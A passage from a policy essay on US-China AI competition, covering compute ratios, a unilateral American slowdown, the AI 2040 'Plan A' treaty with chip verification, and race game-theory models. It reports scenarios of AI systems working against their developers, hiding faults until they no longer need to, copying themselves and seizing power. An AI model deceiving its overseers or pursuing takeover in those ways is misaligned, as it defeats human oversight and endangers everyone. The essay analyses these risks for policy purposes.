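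This also undermines part of the 17-to-1 example. Parrack says each American frontier company could match China's research with a small fraction of its own compute. That is true if China's research is done by a single company, since half of that company's compute is only a seventh of the leading American company's. But if China had pooled half the country's compute in one project, OpenAI would have needed about four-fifths of its chips to match it.

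The Chinese government couldn't easily combine the country's chips for one training run, because they are of many types, sit in many data centres and already serve customers. American companies are also growing fast. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute again in 2026, China's total would have had to grow two and a half times for a pooled project to equal OpenAI. Pooling is a serious danger mainly if American companies are under a tight cap at the time. A cap based on the research of the largest Chinese company would then be far too low, so the US government would have to base it on the largest project China could assemble.

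Capped companies might also lose staff. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, says American companies attract many of the best researchers, including many from China, with higher salaries and access to much more compute. A cap like the one in Larsen and Dean's example would leave each researcher with less than a third as much compute for capabilities work. If it applied to every large American company, researchers could still avoid it by joining a start-up below the threshold or moving abroad. Researchers willing to work on safety would have more compute than before. AI Futures Project suggests reserving 25% of each company's compute for safety research and publishing the results, so that a company gains little by disguising capabilities work as safety work.

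Revenue is less of a problem at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company can sell more than twice as much, though probably at lower prices. Revenue could fall later, when Chinese open-weight models match the ones it is selling, because customers could then run a similar model without paying an American developer. That would leave American companies less money for chips. A slowdown of several months is unlikely to do much harm this way, but one of several years could reduce the compute advantage that was supposed to let the US slow down without falling behind.

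### Numbers, quality and a falling ratio

Having more AI workers can't always make up for their being less capable. On the ExploitBench hacking test, the leading American models completed about half of the attacks and Kimi K3 completed none. Running nine copies of K3 might not have changed that. If China had the better model, the United States could have many AI defenders that all miss the same flaws. Having more workers matters more when the work divides easily, such as checking millions of lines of code for known kinds of mistakes.

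The United States would therefore need to avoid falling far behind. AI Futures Project points out that it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This would be easier under a cap on research than under a moratorium on data centres, because the chips would already be installed and companies could move them back to research within days. Training a better model would still take months. Washington would also have to notice China's progress in time, which could be difficult if China's best model were secret. Public benchmarks would come too late, so American intelligence agencies would need to know about China's internal models.

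The ratio may fall. The American compute lead depends on continued investment, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead". China may also have more chips than usual estimates suggest. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips use about as much power as H100s, that is roughly a million chips, compared with 660,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding the difference to China's total would reduce a ratio of nine to one to about eight to one, which hardly changes Parrack's results. If export controls collapsed and China doubled its compute, the ratio would be 4.5 to one, and the leading American company would do research only about 1.3 times as fast as its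 Chinese counterpart.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period for automated research will come in 2027 and 2028, before China can close the gap with its own chips. That supports Parrack's case for a slowdown in the next two years but not for one in the 2030s.

### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement would make extra compute more useful and each month of delay matter more. In an invented example, automated research repeatedly doubles its own speed, and a Chinese company needs 12 months for the first doubling, six for the second, three for the third, and so on, for a total of 24 months. An American company with 3.5 times the compute would take about 13 months if a is 0.5, so it could start 11 months after the Chinese company and finish at the same time. With a ratio of five to one and a at 0.3, it could start only about four months late.

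So starting a few months late would not necessarily be decisive, provided that the United States used its larger supply of compute at full speed throughout the series of doublings. If it kept its research compute at the Chinese level, it would never recover the lost time. Being three months behind would not matter much at the beginning, but it would matter a great deal by the end. Three months before the Chinese company finished, its research would be only eight times as fast as at the start. An American company three months behind would therefore still be at that speed when the Chinese company had completed all the later doublings.

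Safety researchers want the extra time at that point. AI Futures Project argues that the best time to slow down is late in the acceleration, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems can help to make their successors safe. As an illustration, it supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI systems taking over, and that with careful regulation the United States could stay ahead of China and reduce the risk to about 40%, which would still be enormous.

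Parrack's analysis makes a good case for using the lead before AI research is fully automated, especially to improve security. It gives much weaker support for a unilateral slowdown once automation is under way. A compute advantage might then let the United States win despite starting late, but it would have to race through the months when it most needs time for safety work.

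## AI 2040: a verified slowdown with China, and the fallback without one

If China slowed down too, the United States would not have to race through those months. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the two governments agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, called Plan A, but does not predict it. It estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, so an agreement that lasted could gain roughly ten times as much.

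### From a pause on training to 2040

The agreement begins with an American president who decides, in 2028 or 2029, that the race is out of control and proposes joint regulation to China. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its main assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves realistically and cheats when cheating pays. Events then run in this order, according to Alexander and to a forum post, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*:

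1. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, and all training of new models stops. Companies can still sell the models they have.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes under a ceiling on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time, and progress picks up in the early 2030s.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop again, at AI systems about as good as the best human experts, and put those systems to work on alignment.
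4. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that AI systems are aligned, governments hand them control of things like nuclear weapons. Work on superintelligence follows.

If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause continues.

The agreement would also require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders see their experiments, though customers' conversations would stay private. The companies would not publish model weights, because terrorists or a secret government project could use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that openness would improve safety research and let other companies and countries catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other government could check that it was doing so.

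AI 2040 forecasts that even with this slowdown, the economy will grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans will have jobs by 2036–37. If those forecasts are even roughly right, people who oppose a slowdown because it would delay medical research and economic growth have little to fear from this one.

### Counting the chips

Neither government would trust the other, so the agreement would have to work even if both tried to cheat. It relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Nvidia and Huawei design them, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC manufacture them. Inspectors from both countries would make sure the factories sold only to licensed customers.

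Inspectors would find existing chips by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, then tracing the remaining chips through sales records. The group expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips would go into licensed data centres, where monitoring devices would show the other country what kind of work the chips were doing. Alexander thinks the devices would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

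The cost is trivial for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Taiwan may be a bigger obstacle, since TSMC makes most of its advanced chips there and China claims the island. The US and Taiwanese governments would both find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors in those factories.

### If the agreement collapses

Companies would keep building data centres during the agreement, so if it collapsed, developers could suddenly put much more compute into AI research. Kokotajlo thinks the world might by then have 10 to 100 times as much compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, 100 times as much would make research ten times as fast.

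The group's solution is to put each country's new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other have them. AI 2040 calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

Relying on the destruction of chips seems the weakest part of the plan. A government that expected a new race would badly want to keep its chips and might try to defend them or delay the order to destroy them. Destroying chips also can't erase ten years of published algorithms. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both the monitoring and the destruction work reliably. Otherwise, it would be safer to limit construction.

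The group also considered stopping AI development indefinitely, which it calls Plan S. It prefers Plan A because it expects any agreement to fail eventually. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer pause also gives a secret project more time to succeed.

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group also gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy requires. That is a good reason not to count on ten extra years. But an agreement that collapsed after five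 years would still gain far more time than the United States could alone, provided that the race did not resume at ten times the speed.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem, which is that the weaker country would have less reason to sign Plan A. Agreements normally narrow what countries can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. Under Plan A, each country sees the other's research and bargains over anything it dislikes, and the stronger country would tend to win those arguments. Fixed rules, such as a numerical limit on training, would give China more protection.

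### The shorter slowdown in AI 2027

The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, published in April 2025, begins without such an agreement. In it, researchers at the leading American company find evidence in late 2027 that their newest AI system is working against them. China is about two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

In one ending they do, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they shut it down, return to an older model and build a safer successor whose reasoning people can read. To protect the American lead during this work, the president gives the company its competitors' compute, which raises the company's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The successor is aligned and the United States stays ahead, but the small committee that controls it ends up with enormous power.

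In the second ending, the United States uses a short lead to make AI safe and still wins, which is the kind of slowdown many American supporters of pacing have in mind. It works only because researchers solve the safety problem in a few months, and Kokotajlo doubts that they could. A sufficiently capable AI system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so researchers couldn't rely on finding and fixing them. He isn't sure that even ten years would be enough without help from AI systems.

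### Slowing at home first

Plan A starts with an agreement with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In this version, Congress might require companies to use no more than 20% of their compute for research and development and the rest for customers. He expects China to slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because so much of its progress comes from American work.

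If China refuses, the United States has still gained some time, but it can't keep the invitation open for long. Suppose it starts six months ahead and delays by six months before China agrees to match it. With a spillover share of 0.5, three months of its lead would remain for the agreement to preserve. If Chinese developers kept learning from existing American models and did not slow at all, the lead would be gone by the time the agreement began. The domestic-first plan therefore depends on China answering within about a year at most.

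### What Beijing wants

Beijing's official plans focus mostly on using AI rather than building the most capable model. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no target date for human-level AI. The plan also supports open-source models, which let a Chinese factory or hospital use AI without depending on an American supplier.

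Beijing wants the same independence in chips, as its response to the H200 showed. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had still ordered few H200s, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

China's leading companies sound more like their American competitors. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said that the ban on advanced chips worried him more than money did. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Such talk helps companies attract investors and researchers, so it may exaggerate their plans. But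 it is still a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would lose interest in AGI if the Americans slowed down.

China's binding AI rules deal mainly with what AI services show the public. A 2024 technical standard has companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which include subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy but not loss of control. The main regulation, from 2023, does not apply to models a company keeps to itself, so Alibaba could use a very dangerous model for its own research without filing anything. China would need new rules to match an American limit on research, though it could probably impose them faster than Congress could.

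Chinese officials do write about losing control of AI. In 2024, a standards committee under the internet regulator warned in a safety framework that AI might someday acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from humans. The 2025 version covers the danger more fully, but neither version is binding. President Xi Jinping has said in general terms that AI must remain under human control, including in Washington in September 2026 (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). He has not proposed limits on how fast companies may develop it, and the senior advisers who spoke in Hong Kong in December rejected such limits.

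Many Chinese commentators see the American calls for pacing as a way to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert whom Qi quotes, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded to the slowdown debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

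Although the *Global Times* chose experts who agree with the Chinese government, the experts have a point, since Amodei's September essay also called for tighter chip controls against China. But the United States could disprove the prediction that no company will really slow down.

If American companies slowed down, China would most likely keep roughly its current pace for the first year, because it has too few chips to speed up sharply and its government cares more about spreading AI through the economy. China might reciprocate later if its leaders also came to fear losing control of AI, or if they expected to lose the race otherwise, and the AI Futures Project assumes that both would happen.

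### Three summits and a hotline

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

On the morning of the Washington summit on September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a hotline for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence"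 where Beijing writes "AI". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

A hotline could matter a lot in an emergency. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

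A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But in a speech on November 10, his Treasury secretary, Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could be useful because two countries can't enforce a common ceiling on capability until they agree on how to measure it.

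Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced new limits on China's access to AI chips. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

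Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Compliance with the new agreement would be very hard to check, since software that recommends a target can also select one without human approval.

None of these agreements slows AI development in either country. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

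### What inspectors could and couldn't find

Large data centres are the easiest to verify. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and a frontier training run needs many closely connected chips. Kokotajlo thinks that about 99% of the compute that matters is in data centres large enough to declare.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Satellite images can't show whether chips are serving customers or training a new model. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than serving customers does, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. The monitoring devices would have to detect this kind of training without revealing trade secrets or customers' data, and nobody has yet shown that they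 can do so across a whole country.

Hidden sites are less dangerous than they first appear. About 40,000 chips would be 1.5% of China's roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents. They would need about 60 megawatts, which a government could spread among ten or more ordinary industrial buildings. If they were brought together and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, in about two and a half months. That is a serious AI project, but by the square-root relation it would do research only about an eighth as fast as a project with all of China's chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that recursive self-improvement might cause.

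The 98.5% figure may be optimistic, because Nvidia's sales records don't show where smuggled chips ended up. If the Chinese government helped hide them and inspectors missed one in ten of the roughly 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the secret project would have 66,000 from that source alone. That would still raise its speed to only about a sixth of the full national project's. Kokotajlo wants the United States either to enforce its export controls or to repeal them. Verification is one reason to avoid anything in between, because poorly enforced controls lead to smuggled chips that nobody can trace.

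Algorithms are the biggest difficulty, because researchers can carry ideas in their heads and a better algorithm lets every hidden chip do more useful work. The table shows how long algorithms would have to keep improving before a hidden 1.5% of China's chips could do as much useful work as all of its chips do today, assuming the number of hidden chips stayed the same.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time for 1.5% of the chips to match today's total |
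|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 10 years |
| 1.2 times | 23 years |

The first row is the rate that Moonshot reported between Kimi K2 and K3. A hidden project that matched today's total would not necessarily be dangerous, but a ten-year agreement has to slow algorithmic progress as well as count chips.

Plan A is meant to do this by making research public, so that both countries can object to a dangerous line of work. The drawback is that a secret project could use the same research. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted laws against sharing advanced AI research, because someone might publish an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, so small groups would be unlikely to find such an algorithm. Kokotajlo worried that secrecy would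 make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

Secrecy would not solve the problem of hidden sites either. If only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and accept slower algorithmic progress, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting chips avoids the overhang that Plan A creates, and inspectors can monitor chips more easily than ideas, so it looks safer than Plan A if the two countries can agree to it.

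*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter approach. It would ban some research, limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That threshold would catch much smaller hidden projects, but inspectors would have to visit universities and ordinary companies as well as giant data centres. The proposal acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information.

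### Whether the United States should go first

Supporters of an agreement disagree about whether an American slowdown would make one more likely. Even a small effect could matter as much as the time gained directly. If a 12-month American slowdown gains the world six months by itself and an agreement would gain ten years, then raising the chance of an agreement by five percentage points would add another expected six months, while lowering it by five points would cancel the direct gain.

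The argument for slowing down first is that Beijing doubts American sincerity. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the Washington summit that each country saw the other as the problem. A slowdown that required American companies to give something up would be better evidence of sincerity than another speech, and it would answer Ma's charge directly. Washington would also have working rules to offer China, instead of asking it to accept limits that American companies had never tried.

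The AI Futures Project's account of why China would sign a deal is also an argument against an American slowdown before one. The scenario assumes that the United States is well ahead in 2029 and pulling away, so China prefers an enforced tie to losing. If American companies had already slowed down and let China catch up, a tie would no longer be an improvement for China. It could wait and benefit from the American slowdown without signing anything.

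Which of these effects is stronger depends partly on what Beijing can see. A cap on research compute would be almost invisible from outside, because the same buildings would use the same electricity. Chinese officials could easily suspect that OpenAI was still training its next model in secret, and a delay in releases would not reassure them. For that, American companies would have to publish audited records of their chip use and perhaps let foreign inspectors check them. A moratorium on data centres would be easy to see from space but would do much less to slow research in the first year.

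China can see American data centres, though, so it would know that companies under a research cap could quickly speed up again if talks failed. This helps keep pressure on Beijing, and a long freeze on construction would gradually remove it. If the United States goes first, it should therefore cap research, keep its compute advantage and set a date for reviewing the cap, so that China has a reason to respond before then.

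The monitoring devices would take one to two years to develop, but a unilateral slowdown could last only about one year. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* had already made preparing to coordinate with adversaries one of its two main recommendations for Washington. The United States could develop the devices now and test them in American data centres without losing any of its lead.

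## A crash programme to win: which catastrophes would a national lead prevent?

Some advocates of American leadership think the United States should develop AI as fast as it can, because a large enough lead would keep a dictatorship from dominating the world and leave time for safety work later. A large lead might achieve both, but it would do much less about other dangers, and a crash programme to gain that lead could make some of them worse.

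### The case for winning by a wide margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of this case in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year lead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

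A dictator with that sort of lead could dominate other countries and might never lose power at home. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them, but robots would obey, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner thinks China could gain the lead by stealing American algorithms and building power stations faster. In the decade before his essay, China added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has.

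Aschenbrenner's more original argument is that a longer lead would make AI development safer. With a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous period, but with two years it could stop for six months in the middle or move much of its compute to alignment research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He doesn't expect a treaty to work until China can see that it has lost, because before then either country could break it and win within months. Washington would then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for rules on safety and nonproliferation.

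Aschenbrenner's argument is better than the ones most politicians make, because he wants to use the lead to slow down. Amodei's plan for pacing would do the same. They differ mainly on timing. Amodei wants to start now, while Aschenbrenner wants to build a much larger lead first.

In November 2024, the first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. Neither measure addresses safety. Mateusz, a writer at the think tank Convergence Analysis, cites a journalist's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that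 Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essays' forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected a security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead. This matters for the argument because the US can't rely on its lead for time to slow down if China can steal the technology.

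### Would a lead prevent domination?

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Mateusz notes. If AI can provide such an advantage, an American lead makes Chinese domination less likely, because only one country can gain it first.

It is less clear how long the lead would need to be. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two to three years would produce a gap of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War. A six-month lead, roughly what the United States has now, would equal only five years of ordinary military progress. Military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as normal for six months to equal 20 years. Aschenbrenner thinks months could be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion, mostly through superhuman hacking and small swarms of drones. But most new weapons would still take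 time to manufacture.

A decisive advantage over China would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could disable missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) adds that many of China's nuclear systems are not on a network that AI could hack. An American president would need to be almost certain that an attack would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, and nobody could test it beforehand.

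Mateusz points out that a much more powerful country often fails to get what it wants. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not install the governments it preferred. These examples are less reassuring if the stronger government doesn't care how many people it kills. But they suggest that a country could win the AI race, gain a useful military advantage and still have to bargain with its rival.

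These doubts apply equally to a Chinese lead, so losing six months in a slowdown would matter less.

If AI can provide a decisive advantage, an American victory creates another danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. An AI system that could defeat China's army could also defeat any opposition inside the United States, and whoever controlled it could ignore Congress and the courts. A crash programme would make this more likely by concentrating the work in one secret project. An American lead therefore reduces the risk of domination by Beijing but increases the risk of domination by a few people in Washington or at an AI company. Americans have better institutions for preventing the second, but those institutions were not built for this kind of threat.

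### How a race affects loss of control

A lead reduces the risk of loss of control only if the leader uses it to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, provides the standard model of that choice.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Being careful slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

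Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care which team wins safely.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, and that abilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of

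μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and four teams have a 75% chance. If two teams cut their enmity to 0.5, the chance falls to zero. A higher μ means ability matters more relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, so teams gain less by cutting corners.

If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. As long as s is no more than Δ / e, the follower would rather lose safely, which is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ / e without tempting the follower to overtake.

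Imagine that full safety costs a year of work. The chance of disaster is then:

| Leader's advantage | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

Knowing the rival's ability lowers the risk of disaster when the lead turns out to be large, because the leader can then be careful and still win, but it raises the risk when the teams turn out to be close. On average, the increase is larger. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, revealing both teams' abilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

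The table supports Aschenbrenner's point that a larger lead allows more caution, although people usually cite the race model against racing. In the model, the lead comes from ability, and the danger comes from teams that go faster by cutting safety. Better protection against theft therefore gives the United States a helpful lead, but a crash programme that skips tests does not.

The model's conclusions also depend on assuming that the race happens once, the first AI decides everything, and only the winner's precautions count. The model assumes too that the teams can't negotiate, sabotage each other or submit to a regulator, and that they know exactly how dangerous their work is. A government that underestimated the danger would take more risk than the model predicts.

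### What later models change

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give each country two choices, to pause or to race. A win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. The leader is more likely to win, but not certain to. Winning is worth 1, losing safely 0, and a catastrophe −C.

In their equations, if the two countries are level and the result is fairly predictable, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

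Roussel and colleagues attribute the new results partly to letting catastrophe be much worse than defeat. But the older model can already represent a country with that view by giving it a low e. Limiting countries to two choices seems more important. If countries can adjust their safety levels freely, two evenly matched rivals can keep undercutting each other by tiny amounts until no safety is left. If the only alternative to pausing is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a country gives up much more by cheating. A clear limit may therefore be easier to sustain than a general promise to be careful.

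In this model, a bigger American lead would make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing. A leader with a 90% chance of winning when both countries are equally careful will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1. But the follower will race against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.7, because the pause is its best opportunity to catch up. This is a problem for plans that expect China to sign an agreement because it is losing the race, unless Chinese leaders are also very afraid of losing control of AI.

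It is uncertain whether they are. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising and cite expert statements, American polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump rescinded that order in his first days back in office, and none of this evidence measures opinion in Beijing.

Katzke and Futerman use a simpler example, in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, because holding back is best if the other country does too. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That threshold is low because racing alone is worth so little. If racing alone were worth 8, the threshold would be one in three, and if it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever it expected its rival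 to do. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about how much racing alone is worth.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead

Racing to build a lead and then using it to pause does not necessarily gain any time. If a crash programme brings the United States to automated AI research six months early, and the country then pauses for six months, work on the next generation starts when it would have started anyway. The six months now come after the dangerous point instead of before it. They might be more useful then, because researchers would have better models to study, but the dangerous models would also have existed for six months longer.

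The programme could also leave the United States with a shorter lead. With a spillover share of 0.5, speeding up American development by six months also speeds up China's by three. If Chinese developers did not slow down during the stop and kept learning from American work, a six-month lead would shrink to three months by the end of the stop.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that if a lead could be decisive, the risk of losing control of AI would be high. For a short lead to be decisive, AI would have to improve so fast that nobody could catch up. Safety methods that worked on one system might then fail on a much more powerful one a few weeks later, and there would be no time to develop new ones. Aschenbrenner could answer that this is why the lead must be large. But anyone who thinks a few months could be decisive should worry at least as much about losing control of AI during those months.

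Aschenbrenner also assumes that the winner would choose to slow down. The Trump administration's statements make that doubtful. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. Rendall and colleagues find that the administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that thinks this way would probably use a longer lead to get further ahead. An American lead therefore reduces the risk of losing control only if something forces the government or the companies to use it to slow down, and a crash programme by itself increases that risk.

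### Misuse by small groups

An American lead does little to stop terrorists, because they can use any model good enough to help them build a weapon, even if it isn't the best in the world. But the lead can give defenders a head start. If American researchers find that a new model can design a dangerous virus, defenders can prepare vaccines or tighten controls on DNA orders before anyone can download a similar model.

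How useful that head start is depends on how the United States got it. If China slows down, its open-weight models reach terrorists later. If the United States speeds up with a crash programme that saves six months, then with the same spillover share of 0.5, defenders would have three more months between the American model and its Chinese equivalent, but terrorists would get that equivalent three months sooner.

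Theft would remove even this benefit. Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea could steal the weights of an American superintelligence and use them to develop biological weapons. A programme that improved its models faster than its security would make such theft easier. Safeguards on public models and protection for their weights matter more here than which country is ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat keeping dangerous abilities away from rogue actors as a separate goal from competing with other states.

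### War and sabotage

The larger and more decisive an American lead looks, the more reason China has to stop it. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The American project might stay secret, but its data centres, electricity use and staff would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety.

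The most serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan is that a narrow lead leaves no time for safety, and a wide one gives China a reason to attack while it still can. He admits in a footnote that there will be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". To avoid this, he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. But an attack would be most tempting then, and China would have to trust a country about to become overwhelmingly powerful to keep its promises.

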